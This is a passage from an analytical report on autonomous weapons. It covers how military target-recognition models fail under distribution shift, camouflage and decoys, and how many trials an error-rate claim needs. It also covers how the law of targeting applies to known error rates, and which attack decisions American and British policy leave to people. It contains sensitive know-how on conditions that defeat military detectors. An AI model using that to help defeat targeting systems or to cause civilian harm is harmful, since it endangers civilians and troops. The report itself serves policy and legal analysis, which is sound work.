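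### When the field differs from the test

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested a model and those in which troops use it. A model learns whatever features separate the classes in its training images, including accidental ones. If most of the tanks in the images stood on mud and most of the buses on tarmac, the model may have learned to use the ground to tell them apart. Almost anything that alters an image can cause shift. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) lists place, time of day, flying height, viewpoint, sensor and weather among the differences within and between collections of infrared images taken from drones.

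ARI recounts a case from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in surveillance images. Its image-recognition software was trained on data from Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and Americans tried to use the software to track refugees' movements, it was of little use until they collected satellite images of Ukraine and added them to the training data. ARI takes the story from a podcast interview and gives no error rates, so the case doesn't show how large the problem was.

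Several studies from 2026 do give numbers. They used military vehicles or drones and included realistic kinds of difficulty. None tested a fielded weapon, and armed forces would probably keep the results of such tests secret.

Camouflage is the clearest case, because researchers tested the same detector on the same types of vehicle with and without it. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on whether the detector labels an object correctly and how closely the box it draws fits the object. The score is not the percentage of vehicles recognised. The detector scored 86.6 on 190 photographs of seven types without camouflage, and 56.8 on 303 photographs of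 those types under foliage, nets or special camouflage covers.

The photographs came from the web and were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, so the vehicles were usually easy to see. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. That is a serious weakness for a rule on positive identification, because the seven types included the Russian T-90 tank as well as the American M1A2 and the German Leopard 2. Finding the vehicle at all would also be harder from a drone at several hundred metres, so the drop might be larger, although the study does not establish this.

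Stein and colleagues then used an image generator to add camouflage to the training photographs. The average score on real camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, with no loss on uncamouflaged ones. Results improved greatly for foliage and nets, but the score for the special covers fell from 75.4 to 70.9. The three training runs varied enough that this decline may be chance. Still, a rule-writer who saw only the improved average would have no reason to ask about the covers, which is one argument for retesting every condition after a software update.

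Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, found that a model's accuracy varied widely within a single war. They tested a general-purpose image model, with no extra training on military vehicles, on 289 images cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. It classified 81% of the images correctly on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. They attribute the variation to the quality of the video. A tester with only the first and third videos would have reported accuracy above 80%, far higher than the model achieved on the second.

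*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested how well civilian training carries over to a military setting. The study ran eight families of publicly downloadable detectors on 3,316 frames from 80 unpublished recordings made at military sites in France and Norway. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not tell a tank from a van. The best reached an average precision of about 29 out of 100, even though the box it drew around an object needed to match the true one only roughly. No detector scored above 10 on small objects seen from the air when the boxes had to match more closely.

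Those scores exaggerate the failure somewhat. A detector lost marks if its box left out a tank's gun barrel, although a soldier would care only that it had found the tank. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so nobody can say how much of the difference between them was due to viewpoint rather than place. The study does provide good evidence that training can improve a detector in one condition and make it worse in another. Further training on drone footage of Chinese cities raised one detector's score on the aerial footage from 17.5 to 27.1 and lowered its score on the ground footage from 26.9 to 18.9.

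For defence against drones, the most important measure of a detector is how many drones it misses. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) trained seven versions of two widely used detectors on public collections of thermal images. Even the best combination of detector and training images missed more than 40% of the drones. It did worse when the drones were very small, when the background was a cluttered city, and when the drone and the background gave off similar amounts of heat. The choice of training images affected the results more than the size or generation of the detector, so buying a newer model may help less than a customer hopes. The detectors worked on single frames, and a real system that follows an object over several seconds might catch some of the drones they missed.

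Lenhard and colleagues also explain why the statement has to name the camera. Thermal cameras convert the sensor's signal into a picture by adjusting brightness from frame to frame, and some sharpen the image or print text over it. The publishers of the image collections often don't document these steps. A unit that swaps one thermal camera for another can therefore cause a distribution shift even if it stays in the same place.

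Radar specialists have long separated easy tests from hard ones. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes how researchers do this with MSTAR, a widely used set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. They test under a "standard operating condition" and then under "extended" ones, for instance by training on images taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees and testing on images taken at 30 or 45. A performance statement could copy this good practice. However, the tests cover only the variations that someone thought to record, and *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which presents a newer and more varied collection, notes that most such sets come from simple scenes. Such testing is less common in other fields. According to *SULAND v2* (2026), few studies of landmine detection from ordinary camera images test detectors in conditions that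 differ from the training data, so their published scores may not show which detector would perform best in a real minefield.

Engineers trying to improve a system can also make it less reliable in places where they haven't tested it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a system trained on images from many climates but tested and adjusted only in temperate Europe. Each adjustment fits the system more closely to European conditions, so it may perform worse in the tropics than its training data would suggest. This is a reason to list where a system was tested as well as what its training data contained. Davidovic and Regan think each new environment may need new tests, but concede that it is often hard to say what counts as new. Somebody has to decide that in advance, or the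 unit in the field will have to do so under pressure.

### What a confidence score is worth

A classifier's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often its labels are correct. For example, of the objects it labels "armoured vehicle" with a score of 0.9, about 90% should be armoured vehicles. Testers check this by grouping test objects by score and counting how many labels in each group are correct. If only 60% of the labels in the 0.9 group are correct, the software is overconfident.

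Overconfidence undermines any rule that relies on a confidence threshold. Suppose the rules permit an attack only when the software's confidence score is above 0.9. In fog, the software might still give scores of 0.95 while being right far less often, and the rule would then permit attacks it was meant to forbid. ARI asserts that targeting software will be confidently wrong in unfamiliar environments. It offers no measurements, and some models may well become less confident as conditions get worse, so testers have to find out whether theirs does.

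Calibration can fail even in perfect weather. In the bus example, when the munition flags a vehicle as armoured, it is right about 98% of the time in the first area but only about 33% of the time in the town. The images of individual vehicles could be identical in the two places, so a score calculated from the image alone cannot be correct in both. Someone has to adjust the score for the local traffic or set a different threshold for each area, and the statement should record which mix of vehicles the testers used.

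Davidovic and Regan also call an operator's trust "calibrated" when it matches how well the system performs in the setting where it is used. An operator in the town who had read only "99%" would trust the munition far too much.

### Old data, decoys and sensors that fail together

Some information is correct when it is collected and wrong by the time someone uses it. A vehicle at 60 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in a minute, so a one-minute-old position may point to a different street. Trumbull's 500-foot limit protects only the schools on the operator's list, and in a war a school may have moved to another building since the list was compiled. Testers usually work with fresh data, so the statement should give the greatest age of data at which its percentages still hold. Displays should also show how old each item is. This might have helped the sailors on USS Gettysburg, whose screens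 sometimes showed stale identifications.

Decoys are objects that an enemy builds to resemble a target. Software that recognises armoured vehicles by their appearance or heat may flag a good decoy as readily as a real vehicle. If the first area contained ten decoys and the software flagged them at the same 99% rate, they would attract about a third of all attacks. Each of those attacks wastes a munition and can hurt anyone nearby. If the testers used only real vehicles, they did not measure how often the software flags decoys, and the entry for decoys should be "not tested".

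One response to all these errors is to require two sensors to agree, as Rule 31 C of the Sanremo menu allows. As with the two Patriot batteries in 2003, the benefit depends on whether the errors have separate causes. Suppose two sensors each mistake 10% of buses for armour. If their errors are independent, both will mistake the same bus for armour only 1% of the time, and the share of attacks in the town that hit buses falls from 67% to about 17%. If both are wrong about the same buses, perhaps because engineers trained them on the same examples or because heavy rain affects both, the share stays at 67%, although the crew still sees two confirmations.

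Real pairs of sensors usually fall in between, so testers have to measure the combined error rate by running both sensors on the same objects at the same time and counting how often both are wrong. They cannot work it out by multiplying the separate rates.

### How many trials a claim needs

A percentage is hard to use without the number of trials behind it. If Trumbull's testers had shown the munition 100 buses and it had flagged 10, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 5% and 18%. In the town with 40 buses, the munition would then be expected to flag between two and seven of them.

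A perfect record also needs a number beside it. Suppose the true error rate is p. The chance of getting through one trial without an error is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n independent trials without one is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, testers need enough clean trials that a system with an error rate of p would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them. That gives

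n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

where ln is the natural logarithm, and testers round the answer up.

| Claim, with no errors seen | Independent trials needed |
|---|---|
| Error rate below 10% | 29 |
| Error rate below 1% | 299 |
| Error rate below 0.1% | 2,995 |

For small error rates, dividing 3 by the rate gives roughly the number of error-free trials needed to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. If one error occurs, testers need 473 trials instead of 299 to support a rate below 1%.

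Each figure covers one kind of object in one set of conditions. To show that the munition mistakes fewer than 1% of buses, lorries and tractors for targets, by day and by night, in dry weather and in rain, testers would need 299 trials for each of 12 combinations, or 3,588 in all. They can pool the combinations if they have good reason to think the error rate is the same in each, but the results from Ukraine give some reason to doubt that. Simulation makes it practical to run many trials, but they measure the error rate in the simulated world, and any difference between that world and the real one is another distribution shift.

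The trials must also be independent, which is easy to get wrong. A hundred frames of one bus driving past are much closer to one trial than to a hundred. The 289 images from Ukraine came from only three videos, and most of the variation was between the videos. Splitting a test set by vehicle type also leaves few trials for each type. Stein and colleagues had 93 photographs of vehicles under foliage, or about 13 for each type. Thirteen correct answers out of 13 would support only the claim that the error rate is below about 21%. Their test set was large enough for its purpose, which was to reveal a big drop in performance, but too small to support a rule for a particular vehicle.

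Given these costs, few performance statements will support a claim of one error in a thousand for every object that matters. An honest statement would include some wide ranges and many entries marked "not tested". A rule-writer can still use such a statement by limiting the system to the places and targets for which the evidence is strongest.

### An enemy who looks for the failures

The formula assumes that encounters in use are drawn at random from the same mix of conditions as the trials. This is roughly true of weather and traffic if testers choose the mix well, but not of enemies, who look for conditions in which the system fails and then recreate them. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists stable performance under jamming and deliberate deception among the requirements for radar recognition, along with few false alarms and the ability to cope with unfamiliar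 conditions.

Suppose a system always errs in one rare condition, which makes up a thousandth of the trials, and never errs otherwise. Its average error rate is 0.1%, though there is a 5% chance that 2,995 trials would not include the condition and so would show no errors. The 0.1% average fairly describes the risk if the condition arises only by accident. But an enemy who discovers the condition may be able to bring it about at will, and the error rate is 100% in engagements where they do so. More trials of the same kind would not have made 0.1% a better forecast of that rate.

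An enemy commander can increase the share of attacks that hit buses, without affecting the sensor, by moving his armour from open country into a town. Both of the munition's error rates stay the same, but there are more buses around for each armoured vehicle.

If testers hire people to try to defeat the system, the statement should list the failures they find, how long they tried and how much they knew about the design. It should not give a percentage, because the team chose its trials to cause errors, and an enemy with two years might find failures that the team missed in two weeks. The statement should also give the result for the worst condition tested next to the average, since an enemy will try to make that condition the usual one. If the enemy has captured one of the munitions or watched several of them miss, rule-writers should stop relying on the old percentages, even when the expiry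 date is months away.

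## Applying the law of targeting to known error rates

No treaty sets an error rate above which an attack becomes unlawful. The law of targeting is the part of the law of armed conflict that governs what armed forces may attack and with what care, and it places duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks. A performance statement helps them with some of these duties more than others. For example, it can show how often a munition mistakes a school bus for an armoured vehicle, but not whether the enemy is using a particular bus to move troops.

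### The duties and whom they bind

The main written source of the law of targeting is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it, but many of its rules are also customary international law, which arises from the general practice of states and binds countries outside the treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law, publishes a study that numbers the customary rules, and its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) matches those rules to the Protocol.

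| Duty | Protocol article | ICRC's customary rule | What an attacker must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48 and 52(2) | 1, 7 and 8 | Direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives |
| Doubt | 50(1) and 52(3) | 6 and 10 | Under the Protocol, presume that a person or a normally civilian object is civilian if there is doubt |
| Verification | 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 | Do everything feasible to check that each target is a military objective |
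| Other precautions | Rest of 57 | 15 and 17 to 21 | Choose weapons and targets that reduce civilian harm, give warnings where possible, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful |
| Proportionality | 51(5)(b) | 14 | Refrain if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive |

Trumbull writes in his Lieber Institute article that distinction and proportionality bind the United States as customary law. Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says the same of the duty to verify targets. The customary rule for cases of doubt about a target's status is less clear. The ICRC attributes the presumption of civilian status to the Protocol, and otherwise describes a duty to assess whether there are enough indications to justify an attack. A rule-writer in a country that is not party to the Protocol should therefore get national legal advice, particularly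 on this point.

None of these duties protects the attacker's own troops, so if a munition cannot tell friendly armour from enemy armour, the rules of engagement have to address that risk as a matter of policy.

### What a classifier can establish about a target

Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank usually qualifies by nature. A hill, a hotel that houses troops for a week, or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross can qualify only because of its location or its current or intended use.

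Recognising an enemy tank almost settles its legal status, although attacking a wreck may offer no further military advantage. Recognising a bus that carries soldiers does not, because the software could label every bus correctly and still hit one that dropped off its soldiers an hour ago and is now carrying civilians, an example the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also uses. A recognition test cannot measure this error because the software has recognised the bus correctly. The person who launches the munition would have to know what each bus will be doing when the munition finds it, possibly hours later.

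Objects that become targets through use can also look like civilian ones. The ICRC notes that trucks borrowed by soldiers look like the trucks in which civilians flee. A merchant ship is less likely to match the sonar signature of a military submarine. Rule-writers can therefore delegate attacks on tanks, radars and warships more safely than attacks on objects that become targets through use or location. Limiting delegation to objects that are military by nature mainly prevents errors about status and does much less to prevent errors of recognition. In 2003, Patriot's software misidentified a Tornado aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a target that is military by nature.

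Attacks on people are the hardest to delegate because a person's status can change within seconds. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and a soldier about to raise one may produce similar sensor readings.

Article 51(4) of the Protocol also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective. The ICRC would apply this rule to anyone who activates a system against a type of military vehicle when they can reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. By that test, sending Trumbull's munitions into the town would be unlawful, since they would hit four of the 40 buses there on average. The area with five buses is a harder case, since the chance of hitting at least one is 41%.

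The ICRC also considers it indiscriminate to activate a system without knowing which other objects could trigger it. If a munition's performance statement includes the entry "ambulances not tested", a commander who accepts this view would have to keep the munition away from places where ambulances drive to comply with the law.

### How much doubt is too much

The duty to presume civilian status applies to the particular object the weapon is about to strike. The relevant figure is therefore the share of flagged objects that are armoured vehicles, which is about 98% in the farmland with five buses and 33% in the town.

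Countries disagree about how much certainty they need before attacking. The standards in the first two columns below come from Sari. The other columns are inferences from applying those standards to the munition.

| Source | Standard | Farmland (98%) | Town (33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the Protocol | Even slight doubt calls for more information | Arguably fails | Fails |
| United Kingdom | Only "substantial doubt" protects the object | Probably passes | Fails |
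| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty | Probably passes | Fails |
| Norway | More likely than not that the target is lawful | Passes | Fails |
| United States | Honest belief in good faith, not "mere speculation" | Probably passes | Probably fails |

The American standard depends on what the attacker believes, so a performance statement can change the result. An officer who has never seen the error rates might honestly believe that a flagged vehicle in the town is a tank, but one who knows that two out of three attacks there hit buses could hardly believe it. Ignorance of the error rates is a poor defence because, as Trumbull notes, the law judges combatants on the information they have or reasonably should have.

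Only Norway's standard translates directly into a number, and that number is permissive for a machine. At the tested rates, a flagged object remains more likely than not to be armour until there are almost ten buses for every armoured vehicle. A person weighing a handful of targets, with other information available, would probably stop attacking well before that point, but a group of munitions set to attack everything above the threshold would continue until it was reached. Coalition partners with different standards may also need different settings for a munition they share.

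### What feasible verification demands

The negotiators of Article 57 rejected a draft under which attackers "shall ensure" that they had identified their targets correctly, because nobody could keep such a promise in war. The final text requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, which means whatever is practicable given all the circumstances, humanitarian and military. Compliance with this duty therefore depends on whether the attacker made the feasible checks, not on whether the strike hit the right target.

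Sari divides verification into four tasks:

- gathering information about the object
- assessing how reliable that information is
- deciding whether such an object is a lawful target
- confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that the earlier steps were about

Performance statements are most useful for assessing reliability. The first feasible precaution listed in the American military's law of war manual is to review the accuracy and reliability of the supporting information. A commander who relies on a classifier without looking up its error rates has skipped an easy part of that review.

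Sari and the ICRC disagree about whether people can finish verifying targets before activating an autonomous weapon. The ICRC holds that only humans can determine whether an attack is lawful. Because nobody intervenes after activation, it concludes that the user must assess every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and period of operation, and allow for foreseeable changes. Sari replies that nobody can verify an object before the system has found it, so part of the duty remains until the munition selects a particular vehicle, and the machine must then carry out that part. He argues that the ICRC's premise, applied consistently, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim.

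Sari is right that the last check comes after launch, but people still have to decide before launch whether the machine can make that check well enough. That decision requires much the same assessment of area, time and traffic that the ICRC wants. Sari permits full delegation only to a system that can verify targets to the necessary standard, and only if the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. He concludes that if people could feasibly check a target more reliably than the system, the duty to verify targets generally requires them to do so.

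The evidence needed depends on how the weapon recognises its target. Sari compares two Israeli weapons, relying on the manufacturers' descriptions. The Harpy, a loitering munition, searches for radar transmissions and matches them against a library of hostile air-defence radars. The transmission is also what makes the object a target, so if the library is right, a match leaves little more to decide. The SPICE-250 bomb can use software that has learned what a type of target looks like. The features it learns are only proxies for the legally relevant ones, and they may be accidental, like the mud under the tanks in a set of training images. A rule-writer therefore needs more evidence about a camera-based system, from more kinds of places, before relying on its final check.

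### Whether certainty needs a number

The practical argument for numerical thresholds is that engineers cannot program "reasonable certainty" directly and need a score to put in its place. A staff that doesn't choose one will probably get the manufacturer's default. Sari adds the legal argument that software that holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level does what the presumption requires, because it does not treat the object as a military objective. The question is then whether a reasonable commander would accept that level. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2026) predicts more broadly that AI will probably make some of the law's less determinate elements more objective.

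The opposing argument is that the law requires a reasonable judgment in context, which no fixed number can capture. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he means to sell them, but if he is helping the enemy, he is taking part in the fighting and loses his protection while he does so. A camera might record the same images in both cases. Expert manuals on air and cyber warfare also set no fixed threshold for doubt.

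Sari accepts part of this argument too. Drawing on a 2019 article by Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, he calls the search for one fixed threshold misconceived, because the certainty required depends on how much military advantage is at stake and how much harm a mistake would do. This is compatible with the other half of his position, because a person can set a different number for each mission.

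A simple formula illustrates how the number could vary, although it is not a legal test. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged object is a lawful target, *V* the value of destroying it and *C* the cost of hitting a civilian object by mistake. The expected gain is larger than the expected cost when

*p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *V*).

If a commander rates a mistaken hit on an empty bus as four times as bad as letting an armoured vehicle escape, the probability *p* that the target is an armoured vehicle must exceed 80% before the system may fire. If the bus is full of children and the commander rates the mistake as 99 times as bad, *p* must exceed 99%. A person has to decide how bad each outcome would be before the machine can apply a threshold, and to that extent the defenders of human judgment are right.

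Using the formula to set a sliding threshold is also dangerous. If a commander judges that the value of destroying a target is nine times the harm of a mistake, the threshold falls to 10%, and the munition may attack objects that are nine times as likely to be civilian as military. The presumption of civilian status exists to prevent such attacks. A rule-writer who lets the threshold vary should therefore set a minimum that applies however valuable the target is.

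A confidence score is based only on what the sensor can detect, even when testers have calibrated it for local traffic, so a score of 0.99 for "bus" does not show who is aboard. Confidence thresholds are most defensible for targets that are military by nature, because recognizing such a target is nearly enough to establish its legal status. They are least defensible for people.

### Weighing civilian harm in advance

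Proportionality requires an attacker to compare the expected incidental harm with the concrete and direct military advantage. Recognition rates are of little help in estimating either. The attacker also needs to know the blast radius and how many people are likely to be near the target. Trumbull describes a weapon that searches 100 square miles for tanks over 24 hours. It might strike a tank in an empty field or the same tank in a crowded street, and the expected harm would differ greatly.

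Sari holds that proportionality applies only to attacks directed at a military objective, so a bus mistaken for a tank seems to belong under the rules on doubt and verification. Trumbull, however, discusses mistaken hits on buses in terms of collateral damage. The classification matters because, if the buses count as incidental harm, a sufficiently important target could justify hitting more of them. A cautious staff can require a plan to satisfy both proportionality and the rules on doubt and verification, so that a target's high military value never excuses poor identification.

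The military advantage can also change during the mission. Under the ICRC's reading, attackers must normally assess each strike separately, unless the strikes belong to one concerted attack, such as an attack on all the radars of an air-defence system. Destroying the twentieth armoured vehicle may be worth less than destroying the first, so a rule that permits 20 strikes should not assume that each is worth as much as the first.

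Sari sees three ways to handle proportionality after launch. The munition can send its sensor data to a person to assess, which takes time. It can assess proportionality itself, which he says AI cannot yet do well enough. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects possible collateral harm, which makes it less useful. Breaking off is the easiest to write as a rule, but the software has to detect the civilians first, so the performance statement needs to include how often it misses them. Sari also warns that avoiding all damage to civilian property will be harder for a weapon than avoiding harm to people.

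### Trumbull's restrictions and their assumptions

Besides the limit to night use and the 500-foot (about 150-metre) distance from schools, Trumbull proposes a smaller warhead for attacks in built-up areas. To see what each restriction changes, it helps to write the expected number of people hurt in mistaken attacks as

*B* × *f* × *h*,

where *B* is the number of buses the munition encounters, *f* is the share it mistakes for armour and *h* is the average number of people hurt for each bus it hits.

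| Restriction | What it changes | Factual assumption | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night only | Mainly *h* | Buses are empty at night | Each mistake may hit a full bus |
| 500 feet from schools | *B* | Buses spend the night at schools the operator has listed | *B* stays close to its original value |
| Smaller warhead | Harm to people near a correctly identified vehicle | The warhead still destroys the target | The commander sends another munition, which can also make mistakes |

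In the town, *B* is 40 and *f* is 10%, so four buses are hit on average. If 20 people are injured or killed on each full bus (an invented figure), a daytime mission would injure or kill 80 on average. At night *h* might fall almost to zero. If 36 of the 40 buses are parked inside the excluded zones, *B* falls to four and the expected number of buses hit falls to 0.4. About 17% of attacks would then hit buses, compared with 67% before.

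These are large improvements, but two of the three restrictions depend on buses keeping to a school timetable. In a war, schools may close and drivers may use the buses to evacuate families after dark. The buses would then be full at night and far from any school, so both protections would fail. With 40 evacuation buses on the road and 30 people hurt in each mistaken attack, the expected toll is 120 people hurt, more than on an ordinary afternoon. If anyone reports an evacuation or a school closure, the permission should lapse until the staff has done a new assessment.

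The 500-foot rule also has a gap, because it limits only where the munition flies, and a camera can see much further than 500 feet. The munition might find a parked bus from outside the zone and dive at it, so the rule should also forbid attacks on any object inside the zone. The enemy could shelter real armour there, but that drawback doesn't justify dropping the rule.

A smaller warhead does nothing for the people on a misidentified bus. Anything that can still destroy an armoured vehicle will probably kill them.

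### Turning the results into conditions on use

A rule-writer can now draft limits that the munition's crew and software can apply. The values below are invented and suit the farmland with 20 armoured vehicles.

| Condition | Example | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Four named types of tracked armoured vehicle | Distinction: the targets are military by nature |
| Area | Named farmland, clear of ambulance routes | Distinction and proportionality |
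| Duration | Two hours, with a new assessment before any extension | Keeps the facts behind the assessment current |
| Number of engagements | Ten, then a pause to review the results | Limits total harm if the assessment was wrong |
| Required certainty | At least 95% of flagged objects in this area are armoured vehicles | Doubt |

The certainty condition has to cover every kind of civilian object that the munition might attack. The invented performance statement for this munition also gives a 3% error rate for farm tractors. If there are 30 tractors alongside the five buses, the munitions will hit 0.9 tractors and 0.5 buses on average. Mistakes then make up nearly 7% of attacks, so the farmland fails the 95% condition, which it would have met if the buses were the only civilian vehicles there. The 95% condition still allows about one mistake in every 20 attacks, which is a good reason to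 state the expected number of mistakes beside the percentage.

Duration matters because traffic keeps arriving. Suppose, ignoring the tractors, that the 20 armoured vehicles stay put while five different buses cross the area each hour. In one hour the munitions encounter five buses, and about 2% of attacks hit one. Over eight hours they encounter 40 buses, and the share rises to about 17%, even though the sensor is no less accurate.

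A cap on engagements, by contrast, limits the damage but does not make any single attack more lawful, because each flagged object is as likely to be a bus as before. If only two munitions may attack in the town, they will still hit 1.3 buses on average. The cap therefore cannot make up for failing the certainty condition.

A staff can also demand a higher confidence score. Suppose a stricter setting lowered the rate at which the software recognises armour from 99% to 90%, and the rate at which it mistakes buses for armour from 10% to 1%. In the town, the share of attacks that hit buses would fall from 67% to about 18%. Only testers can find out whether the software can achieve this, and they would have to report both rates at the new setting. If the rules also confine the munition to night use, the testers would need to measure those rates after dark.

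### Fixed limits or case-by-case judgment

The ICRC wants a treaty to impose limits of this kind on every country. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The rest could attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians or civilian objects, and within limits on duration, area and scale. People would also have to supervise them effectively and be able to step in and switch them off.

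The ICRC's main argument for limits is that the user has to assess every possible strike before activation, so the number of possibilities must be small enough for a person to consider. It adds that states read the existing law differently, so written limits would make it clearer, and notes that armed forces already keep most autonomous weapons within similar limits. Sari describes current practice in much the same way, but he expects developments in AI to bring more kinds of targets and environments.

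The argument for judging each attack individually is that the same uncertainty can be harmless in one place and unacceptable in another. Trumbull argues that whether an attack is lawful depends on what the weapon can do and how and where the operator uses it. He notes that circumstances can also change while a conventional long-range missile is in flight, and that the law has never required certainty. By this reasoning, the farmland mission might be lawful with five buses present, but the ICRC's limits would forbid it.

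Trumbull is probably right about the existing law. But case-by-case judgment needs someone with current figures and time to use them, and both are scarce in war. His own restrictions show how an assessment that looks careful can depend on a single fact about bus timetables. A ban on use near civilians is cruder, but it would protect the evacuees even if nobody had thought of evacuations, as long as someone noticed there were people in the area.

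Governments have not settled whether to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. The experts negotiating on these weapons under a UN convention on conventional arms dropped that limit from their draft, and in August 2026 the ICRC asked them to restore it. In November the convention's member states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

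A government's rules of engagement may be stricter than the law, so it could adopt the ICRC's limits now as its default. It could let a named senior commander relax one limit for a stated mission, based on written evidence about the weapon's performance and the civilians present. Forces would lose some opportunities, such as autonomous attacks on borrowed trucks that carry ammunition, but they could still attack those trucks with weapons whose operators choose each target.

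## Deciding which decisions stay with a person

An attack by an autonomous targeting system involves at least seven decisions, and a staff can assign each one to a higher commander, the operator or the machine. A rule that lets a named senior commander relax one limit assigns only that power, and "a person must stay in control" is too vague to settle who should hold the others.

### Seven decisions that a staff can assign separately

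| Decision | What speaks for a higher commander | What speaks for the operator | What speaks for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating the system | Knows about ceasefires and other units | Knows the weapon's condition and the local weather | Can respond to a surprise attack, if a person armed it for that purpose |
| Approving an area | Has reports on civilians and friendly forces | Often notices changes on the ground first | Very little: it can keep to a boundary but not judge where one should run |
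| Approving a target type | Has lawyers, intelligence and the performance statement | Knows how the software has behaved lately | Very little: the choice needs a judgment about military advantage |
| Verifying one target | Can consult sources the operator lacks | Can look at the current picture and notice something odd | Is fast and needs no radio link |
| Firing | Can weigh wider consequences | Can act within seconds | Can engage many missiles at once |
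| Aborting | Hears first about a ceasefire | Sees the bus on the screen | Can break off when no person can reach it |
| Changing the limits | Can weigh the whole operation | Can tighten a limit at once | Can tighten a limit under a rule set in advance |

A higher commander should usually decide the areas and target types. Both decisions depend on information from outside the weapon, such as which roads ambulances use, and both can normally wait an hour. Activation is the last moment a person can check that information before the munition starts to search. A sensible split is for the higher commander to permit launches during a stated period, and for the operator to activate the munition only after confirming that the information is still correct.

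Human verification is a person's check, before the weapon strikes, that the object the machine has selected is a lawful target. Rules on verification and firing have to specify what happens if the operator doesn't respond. Suppose a munition finds a match, circles for 15 seconds and sends video to the operator. It can be set to dive unless the operator stops it, or to dive only if the operator approves. If the operator is busy with another munition, the first setting means that a bus mistaken for a target is hit, while the second means that a real tank escapes. A rule that requires only that "the operator supervises each attack" doesn't specify which setting to use.

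Everyone who might notice a mistake should be able to abort the attack. A mistaken abort usually wastes a munition or lets a target escape, although in missile defence people can die as a result. An abort also has to reach the weapon before impact. Suppose, using invented figures, that the weapon's dive takes eight seconds, its video arrives two seconds late and the abort signal takes another second. The operator then has five seconds to notice a mistake and react. Testers should measure the actual dive time and delays.

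The case for letting the machine decide is weakest when the decision is to loosen a limit, because the machine would rely on the sensors that the enemy is trying to deceive. The same reason counts against letting software choose its own rules of engagement. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked governments to keep two safeguards in a draft international text: an assurance that only a human can change a system's target and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the system. The first is harder to apply than it sounds, because engineers may call a change of limits route planning. For example, a munition changes its own limits if it finds nothing in its area and extends its search into the next valley.

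### American and British policy

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon updated in January 2023. Its central requirement is that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must make it possible for commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must also use appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, a news report from Fakti, describes the directive as requiring commanders and operators to exercise that judgment, but the actual requirement is slightly weaker because a weapon can allow for judgment that nobody exercises.

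The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to verify each target. A commander could approve the area and target type, have the munition activated, leave it to verify targets and fire, and still comply. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The exceptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot's automatic mode fits this description.

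In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy that ordered faster adoption. It called for AI contracts to permit "any lawful use" and gave officials a way to waive requirements not set by statute. The memorandum did not change the directive's sentence on human judgment, and Fakti was still presenting the 2023 version as American policy in the autumn of 2026. But much of the directive is policy rather than statute, so officials might be able to waive the reviews it requires. A rule-writer should therefore record which version of the directive applies to a weapon and whether anyone has waived part of it.

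British policy since 2022 has opposed weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the American one. In 2026, the British debate has been about whether the armed forces should stop requiring a person to choose targets. In *Autonomous military targeting*, published by the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) raised concerns about human control, civilian casualties and the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. The lack of records matters to this decision because, if the ministry doesn't count the civilians its attacks harm, it cannot show whether attacks in which no person chooses the target are safer or more dangerous than the ones they replace.

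### The text that governments adopted in Geneva

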